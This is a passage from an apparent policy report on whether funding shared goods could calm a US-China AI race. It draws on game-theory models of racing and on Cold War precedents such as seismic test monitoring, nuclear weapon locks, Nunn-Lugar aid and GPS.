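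These tools were far from ready in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues called the development of methods for checking chip use "nascent". The devices would have to withstand tampering by the chips' owners, and the paper suggests spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, has been used on ordinary software for decades, but Bucknall and colleagues judged the existing methods inadequate for language models. In May 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues) still listed the lack of verification mechanisms among the practical obstacles to an agreement. Neither paper estimates how often cheating would go unnoticed, but together they give little reason to assume a detection rate above one-half, which the worked example needs.

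A single funder could pay for much of the missing research, since one good design serves everyone. Persuading countries to use it is harder, because inspectors who count chips may also learn how a data centre protects itself. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, addressed a similar worry by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might report only that a training run had stayed below a limit.

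### When knowing more is dangerous

Another reason to keep such a report narrow is that a tool that shows whether a rival is keeping its promise may also show how far ahead the rival is. Capability leaderboards are designed to show this, and knowing it can make a race more dangerous.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone, with a value of 0.

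A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus a quantity that they call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | Neither team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, maximum skill 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, maximum skill 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

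Ignorance is safest, but developers usually know something about their own abilities, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. When both teams know everything, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. When teams know only their own skill, a highly skilled team takes fewer risks because it expects to win anyway. Disaster is then likely only if the winner is unskilled, which can happen only when both teams are unskilled.

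The result reverses in the lower row. Publishing everyone's abilities lowers the risk if rivals are less hostile and skill matters little compared with cutting corners. Both conditions matter. If enmity is still 0.5 but maximum skill is 2, public knowledge is again more dangerous, with a risk of 23 percent against 19.

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption in a similar model of two states. It adds a measure of "decisiveness", meaning how much a lead improves the odds of winning. With a lead of 0.5, a state has a 62 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and a 99 percent chance if it is 10. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances so little that states mostly don't do it.

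In this model, public information leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, and states that discover they are close to cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information makes the race safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

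The researchers illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles without showing that he had them. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented that build-up. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 started the space race by publicly demonstrating a lead that turned out to be small. These cases show that the effects are plausible, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

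For a funder, the timing of disclosure may therefore matter as much as its content. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. They suggest states probably believe a race is decisive when they expect fast and certain progress. Publishing close comparisons of American and Chinese models would be riskiest then.

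Their model also contains a free-riding problem. If the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, each state bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival gets part of the benefit. When neither state knows its own ability and enmity is 0.9, making both sides equally responsible for overall safety cuts the level of safety each chooses by 45 percent, unless it was already at the maximum. A donor might try to offset this by paying for safety research that both states can use, but that carries its own risk.

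### When safer technology leads to more risk

Suppose a state can deploy either a cautious version of an AI weapon, with a 2 percent risk of disaster, or a powerful version, with a 20 percent risk. It chooses the cautious one. Researchers then find a way to cut the powerful version's risk to 10 percent, and the state accepts that risk and switches to the powerful version. Both versions are at least as safe as before, but the risk the state runs has risen from 2 to 10 percent. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made a riskier option safer.

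In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when this happens in a race. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, and each can see how much the other has. In every period, each state decides whether to wait or to deploy some version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states, unless the state deploying it has reached the highest level of knowledge and can do so safely. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

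In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. They look at the least dangerous stable outcome for each level of risk. If the most powerful AI each state could deploy carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states wait for as long as one is ahead. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker version. Below 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore end the waiting and increase the overall chance of disaster.

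The result reverses once states would deploy their most powerful systems anyway. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk, because they can no longer make states less cautious. Bitter enemies reach this point sooner than moderate rivals, so safety research is more likely to help when relations are bad. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or should concentrate on making a less powerful alternative safer.

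The same effect can undo the gains from early detection. In the stag hunt above, required trust was 1/2. If a new safety method adds 0.5 to both payoffs from racing, required trust rises to 3/4. It rises only to 2/3 if the restrained side also gains 0.5 because its rival's racing endangers it less. If the method adds more than 1 to both payoffs from racing, mutual restraint is no longer stable. A funder should ask whether a safety tool mainly helps developers who hold back or makes it safer to race.

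Goods that spread technical knowledge can also make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the laggard is. The published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains that, in the model, a state far behind a moderately hostile rival deploys a risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it can make the race more dangerous. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe system, and helping it catch up makes the race safer. Open model weights could therefore reduce the second state's incentive to gamble or bring the first back into the race. A donor would need to know which situation it faced.

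### Which research gives the most away

Bucknall and colleagues examine which safety research rivals could share without giving away capabilities. Some safety techniques also improve performance, as training models on human ratings of their answers did. Tests can help a rival too. Asking a model to think step by step began as a way to draw out its best performance and later became part of how some models work. A measure of a dangerous skill can also guide someone trying to build that skill.

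They consider four risks of working with a rival: the work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They therefore judge it easier to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder areas.

| | A danger of cooperating | A way to limit it |
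|---|---|---|
| **Easier: verification** | Inspectors learn about sensitive hardware | Check only claims that both sides already know about |
| **Easier: protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents** | States push standards that favour their own companies | Write down knowledge that both sides already share |
| **Harder: infrastructure, such as shared computers and software** | A rival uses it to build stronger models | Share general testing software instead of computing power |
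| **Harder: evaluations, such as tests of hacking skill** | Tests reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | Test less sensitive traits, such as bias |

The ranking is a judgment based on the nature of each field, not a measurement of how much capability any project had leaked. It still leaves a funder with an awkward choice between evaluation software, which is available now but belongs to a field that rivals find harder to share, and verification tools, which are easier to share in principle but many of which do not yet exist. A rival that helps design a verification tool could also leave itself a hidden way to cheat. The paper recommends developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

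### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The worked example began as a prisoner's dilemma, but people disagree about whether the real contest is one. If it is, trust between Washington and Beijing cannot stop the race unless something also changes the payoffs. If the contest is already a stag hunt, better information about each other's intentions might be enough to stop it.

People who think racing is always the better choice point to the disadvantage of stopping alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a treaty on AI safety "seems fanciful", in a passage that *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes and disputes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable work. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute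 replied that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

This is a good argument against stopping alone, but stopping alone is a mistake in a stag hunt too. To show that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, a critic must also show that a state would prefer to race if it knew its rival had stopped. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) deny that it would. They accept the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. But they argue that a race would then risk great-power war, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They call the contest a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

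In a Fortune essay, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) also describe the contest as a stag hunt. For them, the stag is partly preventing dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat, and partly the commercial benefit of developing AI together. They reason that AI models are non-rival but excludable, and that such goods give rise to stag hunts. This doesn't follow, because the type of game depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. A government might agree that anyone can use a model without depleting it and still want its army to have a better one first. They give no payoffs, and they compare the stag hunt with a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward a cliff, but don't discuss the prisoner's dilemma.

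Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to pause or to race toward superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk that the winner loses control, which would harm both sides. They measure that harm against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The results below come from their formulas for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, when both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The paper does not report required trust, but it can be calculated from the payoffs.

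| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Required trust |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Racing pays even against a trusted rival |
| 2 times | 79% |
| 3 times | 48% |
| 5 times | 20% |
| More than 8.9 times | None, since pausing always pays |

Both camps can therefore be right, given their own estimates of the danger. A government that sees loss of control as a damaging accident has reason to race whatever its rival does, while one that sees it as the end of civilisation may prefer to pause even if its rival doesn't. Shared evidence of danger could move a government down the table. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would lower the thresholds by making defeat less harmful, and research that made the path to superintelligence clearer would raise the thresholds. If both states were much less sure that superintelligence could be built, pausing would always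 be the better choice once the harm from losing control exceeded 2.2 times the value of winning, instead of 8.9 times.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 15 percent. At 5 percent, mutual restraint would become stable only when losing control was 2.9 times as bad as a safe win was good, instead of 1.6 times. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys of AI researchers, which record opinions rather than measure the risk. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which called for the ban, but anyone can check the mathematics.

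They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, so a pause may be closer than people assume. This is the weakest part of the paper. Much of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and it includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The model depends on how serious those in power believe the danger is, and that belief can weaken.

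Two RAND studies suggest that the game may change as the technology develops. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both kinds of game in one model, where the best strategy depends on early returns from investment and on beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation.

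The two powers may also face different incentives. Suppose that one state in Roussel and colleagues' model has a lead that gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both behave alike, and that the harm from losing control would be three times the value of a safe win. The leader would pause whatever its rival did. The laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped, because racing is its best chance of catching up. It would agree to pause only if the harm rose above about 3.6 times the value of a safe win. The most useful shared good would therefore change the laggard's view of the danger or give it less to fear from coming second, rather than only show that the leader had stopped.

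## What happened when one side of the nuclear rivalry paid for a shared good?

During the Cold War and for two decades after it, the United States paid for a way to detect nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away, and for help with keeping nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or falling into the wrong hands. Its nuclear rivals could benefit from both. Better monitoring made a test ban easier to negotiate, but governments decided to stop testing mostly for other reasons. The help with weapons safety had clearer effects, especially where the recipient was short of money and its scientists already knew the Americans.

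### A network to detect Soviet tests

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test sends out only seismic waves, which could be mistaken for those of an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors wherever instruments recorded a tremor that nobody could identify. The Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

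Nobody knew how many such tremors there would be. According to Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), scientists that summer had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a small American test in Nevada. In 1959 a US government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, when American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government provided the money through Project Vela, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency.

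Vela's best-known product was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which originally had 123 stations. By 1967 Vela had contributed about $9 million, American institutions more than $2.7 million and foreign scientific organisations perhaps more than $6.5 million, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. Defence money covered only about half the total. The gift probably drew in the hosts' money rather than replacing it, because many had lacked modern equipment and now had a reason to pay for staff and upkeep.

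Every station used the same instruments and marked each record with a calibration pulse, so researchers could compare measurements from across the network. An American centre copied the records onto film for scientists in the United States and abroad. The stations covered most of the non-communist world (*The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, 2019). The Soviet Union and China did not take part, but seismic waves from their territory still reached stations in other countries. Six stations of the new network recorded the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test, in October 1961.

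The network was a scientific success. During the 1960s the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located rose three- to fivefold, and the results helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. But Vela's funding ended after 1967, and no other agency fully replaced it. By the mid-1970s, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit for maintenance and calibration. Keeping the network going would have taken a small sum for a country that was still regularly testing nuclear weapons. A panel convened by the National Academies asked for at least $860,000 a year.

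### How better data affected the talks

At first, new data made agreement harder. In August 1958, experts from both sides recommended a system of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 percent of seismic events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Five months later, American negotiators reported that, based on further tests in Nevada, the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons. The Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear the true number was about zero.

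American scientists also studied how a country might cheat on a test ban. In 1959 Albert Latter of RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Later experiments suggested that the method was much less effective and harder to carry out than Latter had feared, but by then critics of a ban had used it as an argument for years.

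Vela's research eventually produced more favourable results, and the two sides moved closer on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow each year.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No agreed number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, with no figure given | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

In 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test, a country that cheated once would have a 70 percent chance of escaping detection, and one that cheated five times would have a 17 percent chance.

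By 1962, Vela data indicated that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year above the magnitude threshold the Americans had proposed. Three inspections a year would have covered 20 to 30 percent of those, close to the share Washington had thought sufficient two years earlier. The comparison is imperfect, because the Americans had since dropped the threshold and wanted to ban smaller tests too. Better data had removed much of the technical disagreement, but the two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections.

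### The treaty that left out underground tests

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on a full ban and agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty contains no arrangements for verification, because the negotiators assumed that each country's own instruments would be enough. It therefore needed a shared seismic network less than later test-ban treaties did.

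The test ban treaty had stronger causes than seismology. Large tests in 1961 and 1962 had increased radioactive fallout around the world, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The United States was also moving away from very large warheads, so it had less military need for tests in the air. Doubts about seismology's reliability helped keep underground tests out of the treaty, but Congress might well have rejected a full ban even if Moscow had accepted more inspections.

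The treaty also helped improve monitoring. American military chiefs supported it on condition that the government continue testing underground and improve its ability to detect violations. Richards and Zavales find that the greatest improvements in monitoring came after 1963, when the United States had Soviet underground tests to study. The most useful method compared seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, the surface waves from earthquakes are on average more than six times as large as those from explosions.

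By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level Washington had wanted in 1963, but no full ban followed within the next few years, which suggests that inadequate monitoring was not the main obstacle. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed, or about one a week. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union tried again to negotiate a ban in 1977 and made significant progress, according to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, but the talks stopped in 1980. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Sykes and Evernden, 1982) concluded that the technical means to police a full ban existed and that the remaining issues were political.

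### Norway's experts and the stations in Kazakhstan

American money also affected a smaller country, Norway. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large group of seismic instruments in the south-east of the country, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. NORSAR developed around them. The United States cut its support in 1976, when the Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva to design a monitoring system for a future treaty. Norwegian scientists became some of the group's most active members. It ran worldwide trials of data exchange in 1984, 1991 and 1995–2000, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. All three worked at NORSAR and may overstate its importance, but American defence money plainly helped Norway acquire expertise that it later used to promote a full ban on nuclear tests.

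Instruments outside the Soviet Union still had an important weakness. A given explosion produces stronger seismic waves in the hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, than in the rock at the Nevada site. Later formulas cited by Richards and Zavales relate magnitude to yield, Y, in kilotons:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

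A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a test of exactly 150 kilotons there has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had cheated. American analysts made some correction for the difference but disagreed about how large it should be, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations. Better measurements inside the Soviet Union could reduce false accusations as well as catch real cheating.

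On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the project's purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and also mentions improving estimates of yield. American university scientists set up the first station near Semipalatinsk on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that it was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

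This time the Soviet Union also contributed, by giving access. Its leaders had their own reasons for doing so. They had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Communist Party leadership told its propaganda department to promote the project and ordered a television report from one of the stations. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the hosts made the Americans switch off their instruments during tests.

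Mikhail Gorbachev had already decided to offer monitoring, so the stations did not persuade the Soviet government to accept it. They made the offer believable, which a speech could not have done after decades of Soviet refusals. In 1988 the two governments ran an official experiment in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later they agreed on verification rules for the treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons and brought the treaty into force. The private project probably made these steps easier, but the Reagan administration continued testing and did not accept the project's argument for a ban.

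### A treaty whose monitoring works

A full ban became politically possible after the Cold War ended. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The negotiators relied heavily on the work of the Group of Scientific Experts, which had spent almost twenty years developing a monitoring system that governments might never have used. Without that work, the negotiators would have had to design the monitoring during the talks and might have missed the opportunity for a ban.

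The treaty's International Monitoring System is planned to have 337 facilities to record seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. It uses some stations from the American National Science Foundation's network, according to the foundation's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996), but the member states share the system's running costs. Much of the data is a club good, because only states that have signed the treaty receive it. But any state can sign, and the treaty's organisation has also supplied data for tsunami warnings.

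By late 2021 the treaty organisation had certified 303 of the facilities. The system detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, which Ringdal and colleagues treat as confirmation that the verification arrangements are adequate. Under the treaty, member states rather than the organisation's staff judge whether anyone has broken it.

The treaty itself is still not in force, thirty years after President Clinton signed it (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, September 2026). It can take effect only after 44 named countries have all ratified it. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), but it is not one of the 44. The United States and China have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification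 in 2023.

In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The monitoring system's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, so it cannot easily settle the dispute if the alleged tests were very small. In August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems were also threatening the monitoring.

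Still, North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998. Monitoring has probably helped by making any sizable secret test risky. But the major nuclear powers had already learned much from their earlier tests and can now study much of the rest with computers, so they give up less by not testing than they would have in 1963. Better detection mattered most in the 1990s, when governments already wanted to stop testing and the scientists had a system ready.

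### Locks for a rival's weapons

The United States considered helping its rivals secure their nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied soldiers might otherwise have been able to use the weapons. His officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

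*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) asks why the United States shared this kind of safety and security technology with some nuclear powers but not others. Ding's explanation depends on how complicated the technology was.

| Country and period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Shared it |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
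| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

The early locks were simple enough that a rival needed little more than a description of the idea. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about American safeguards at a conference in Michigan. Anyone could use that information, and it revealed very little about American weapons. Soviet engineers could build similar locks without giving Americans access to their warheads. The Soviet Union did develop such controls, but its leaders had always wanted tight central command of nuclear weapons, so it is hard to know how much the American disclosure contributed.

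Later locks were part of the weapon's internal electronics, and some could disable the weapon after several wrong codes. To fit one, an engineer would have to understand the warhead's design. Explaining why a lock was hard to bypass might also reveal how to bypass an American one. Much of the necessary knowledge was tacit, which means specialists had learned it through practice and could not easily write it down. Ding argues that specialists will share such knowledge only after they have worked together long enough to trust each other and to know which subjects to avoid.

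American and Russian weapons scientists met at each other's test sites during the 1988 experiment to measure explosions, and their laboratories began regular exchanges in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement that let them share technical information on the safety and security of warheads. The measurement project had thus helped the two countries work on protecting them a few years later.

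American contacts with China were more limited. Chinese specialists asked about the locks in the early 1990s, and Washington declined to share them. Accusations of Chinese nuclear spying ended most of the laboratories' cooperation in 1999. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) blames the refusal to share the locks on a lack of earlier engagement, but there had been some. Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes Chinese scientists visiting Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1978. Its former director Harold Agnew later toured China's nuclear test site and brought home rock samples that colleagues wanted for their work on seismic waves. Trust between a few scientists was evidently not enough to change policy in Washington.

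Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks, which would keep a weapon from working without a code, might also contain a hidden "kill switch" that let the manufacturer disable the weapon. Pakistan could not rule this out without understanding every part. Accepting American help with installation would also have shown Americans how the warheads worked and perhaps where they were. Pakistan developed its own locks, and the United States instead spent almost $100 million after 2001 on equipment and training to protect the arsenal, The New York Times reported in 2007.

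American officials also hesitated because they feared risk compensation: with better control over its weapons, Pakistan would keep them closer to readiness, and the overall risk would rise. A supplier can make this argument against almost any safety measure, and in Pakistan's case it was a prediction, not an observed result.

Ding's account fits all four cases, but so does the simpler explanation that political relations made the difference. Russia in the 1990s was weak and fairly friendly, while Washington suspected China of espionage and had imposed sanctions on Pakistan for its 1998 tests. Four cases cannot separate the effects of technical trust and better political relations, particularly since each encourages the other. The early Soviet case is the most useful for telling them apart, because relations were at their worst in those years and an idea still reached the Soviet Union, thanks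 to its simplicity.

### Paying for the rival's weak point

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its successor states had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and little money to guard them. Secure storage was a weakest-link good, meaning that every country's safety depended on the least secure site. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year on securing and destroying the weapons. The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on the programme over the next two decades, and other American departments spent billions more on related work.

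The money bought private goods, such as fences, railway carriages and the work of cutting up missiles. Together these produced a global public good, because a bomb stolen in Russia could have exploded anywhere. According to its published totals, the programme had deactivated about 7,600 warheads, destroyed 900 long-range missiles and dismantled 33 missile submarines by the end of 2012. It had also sealed 194 nuclear test tunnels and boreholes, many of them at Semipalatinsk, where the American seismologists had set up their instruments in 1986.

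The recipients let American officials check how they used the equipment, which the Soviet Union would hardly have allowed ten years earlier. But the payments did not cause every reduction, because an arms control treaty signed in July 1991 required Russia to destroy many of the missiles. There, the American money mostly made the work faster and safer. In Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, the money was part of a larger bargain in which all three gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory. Critics in Congress complained that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons, another form of the crowding-out problem. They had a point about budgets, but without the aid, the Russian government of the 1990s, which could not always pay its soldiers, would probably have spent much less on guarding the stores.

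In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement, which expired the following June. It had more money by then and no longer wanted to be treated as an aid recipient. It also objected to American access to sensitive sites and to terms that protected the United States and its contractors from liability for accidents. A narrower arrangement replaced the old one, but Russia ended most joint work on securing nuclear material at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had wrecked relations. The missiles stayed destroyed, but guarding nuclear material, making repairs and carrying out inspections depended on later Russian decisions, and the Americans lost most of their ability to observe them.

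### What carries over to AI

The United States could build its seismograph network without Moscow's permission, but checks on AI training would need instruments inside the rival's data centres. A funder would need the rival's permission to install them, as the American scientists did in Kazakhstan. The 1986 stations there are therefore the closer precedent for AI, and Soviet leaders allowed them only because they already wanted to prove something.

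A research programme on AI verification could still be useful, because it could have a system ready if politics changed, as the Group of Scientific Experts did. Its first results might be discouraging. In 1959, estimates based on a handful of explosions made a test ban look nearly impossible to police, and they were badly wrong. Early trials of AI verification will rest on similarly thin evidence, so governments would be unwise to treat the first error rates as permanent. But the error rates could also get worse, because AI developers keep changing their chips and methods, whereas the planet seismologists studied stayed the same while their instruments improved.

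The network's hosts also gained knowledge of earthquakes, which they wanted for its own sake. AI testing tools can offer a similar benefit because companies want reliable products. But seismology did little to help anyone build a better bomb, so it largely avoided the safety-capability paradox. As another example of that problem in AI, RAND notes that research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those would be especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

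The history of the locks suggests starting with what a government can explain in public. An accident-reporting procedure, or a rule that two people must approve a dangerous action, resembles the basic safeguards of 1962 in that a rival can make its own version. Security hardware inside a data centre is closer to the later locks, because installing it requires detailed knowledge of the owner's systems. RAND therefore considers rules for managing risk and reporting incidents a safer subject for cooperation with China than technical work. It adds that the United States could also learn from China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

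Paying to secure a rival's weak point is harder to copy, because China's leading AI companies are not bankrupt and neither government would readily let the other's contractors inspect the servers that hold its best models. The Nunn-Lugar approach may suit poorer developers in other countries, or volunteer projects whose software both powers use. Even there, the funder would probably lose influence as the recipient became richer.

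Contacts between specialists may be easier to keep up than the payments. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation in the field, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In July 2026, however, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre for two days of unofficial talks.

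## Will a rival rely on a good that the other side controls?

Nuclear arsenals are especially sensitive, but worries like Pakistan's fear of a hidden kill switch in American weapon locks can also arise over a civilian service such as satellite navigation. The United States made its Global Positioning System (GPS) free to the whole world, and people everywhere came to use it, but Europe, Russia and China still paid for systems of their own.

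### A free signal and its copies

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. It only listens, so an extra user costs the owner nothing. The first set of satellites cost $12 billion to put into orbit, and in 2012 the system cost just over $2 million a day to run, according to Time's *How Much Does GPS Cost* (2012). American taxpayers cover the whole bill, and US law requires the civilian service to be free of direct user fees, as the US government explains in *Who Pays for GPS?*

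Until 2000 the Pentagon deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a position could be wrong by roughly 100 metres. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended this at midnight on 1 May and promised civilians up to ten times more accuracy. The same statement noted that the United States could still deny GPS signals to a particular region if its security were at stake. In 2007 the Pentagon went further and decided to buy future satellites without the degradation feature, according to Millner, Maksim and Huhmann (2022), in *BeiDou*, who also give most of these dates:

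| System | Owner | Work began | Worldwide service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | United States | 1973 | 1993 |
| GLONASS | Soviet Union, then Russia | 1976 | 1996, and again from 2011 |
| BeiDou | China | 1994 | 2018 |
| Galileo | European Union | 1999 (first proposal) | 2016 |

GLONASS began as a Cold War military project, before civilians anywhere relied on GPS, so Russia's later decision to keep it is better evidence of whether a rival will rely on a good the other side controls. By 2002 only 7 of its 24 satellites still worked, and Russia rebuilt the full set even though GPS was free and the United States no longer degraded its civilian signal.

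Europe's reasons were more explicit. In March 2002 the European Commission argued that, because GPS was mainly military, there was "always a risk of civilian users being cut off" in a crisis, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002). It also complained that nobody guaranteed the service, and it predicted that Galileo would create 100,000 jobs. In *Inside Galileo*, Hein, a German engineer who took part in the negotiations with Washington, is sceptical of such forecasts. He thinks only two of the many official reasons were sound: ending dependence on a single foreign military system and winning a place in a leading industry, neither of which a free American signal could achieve.

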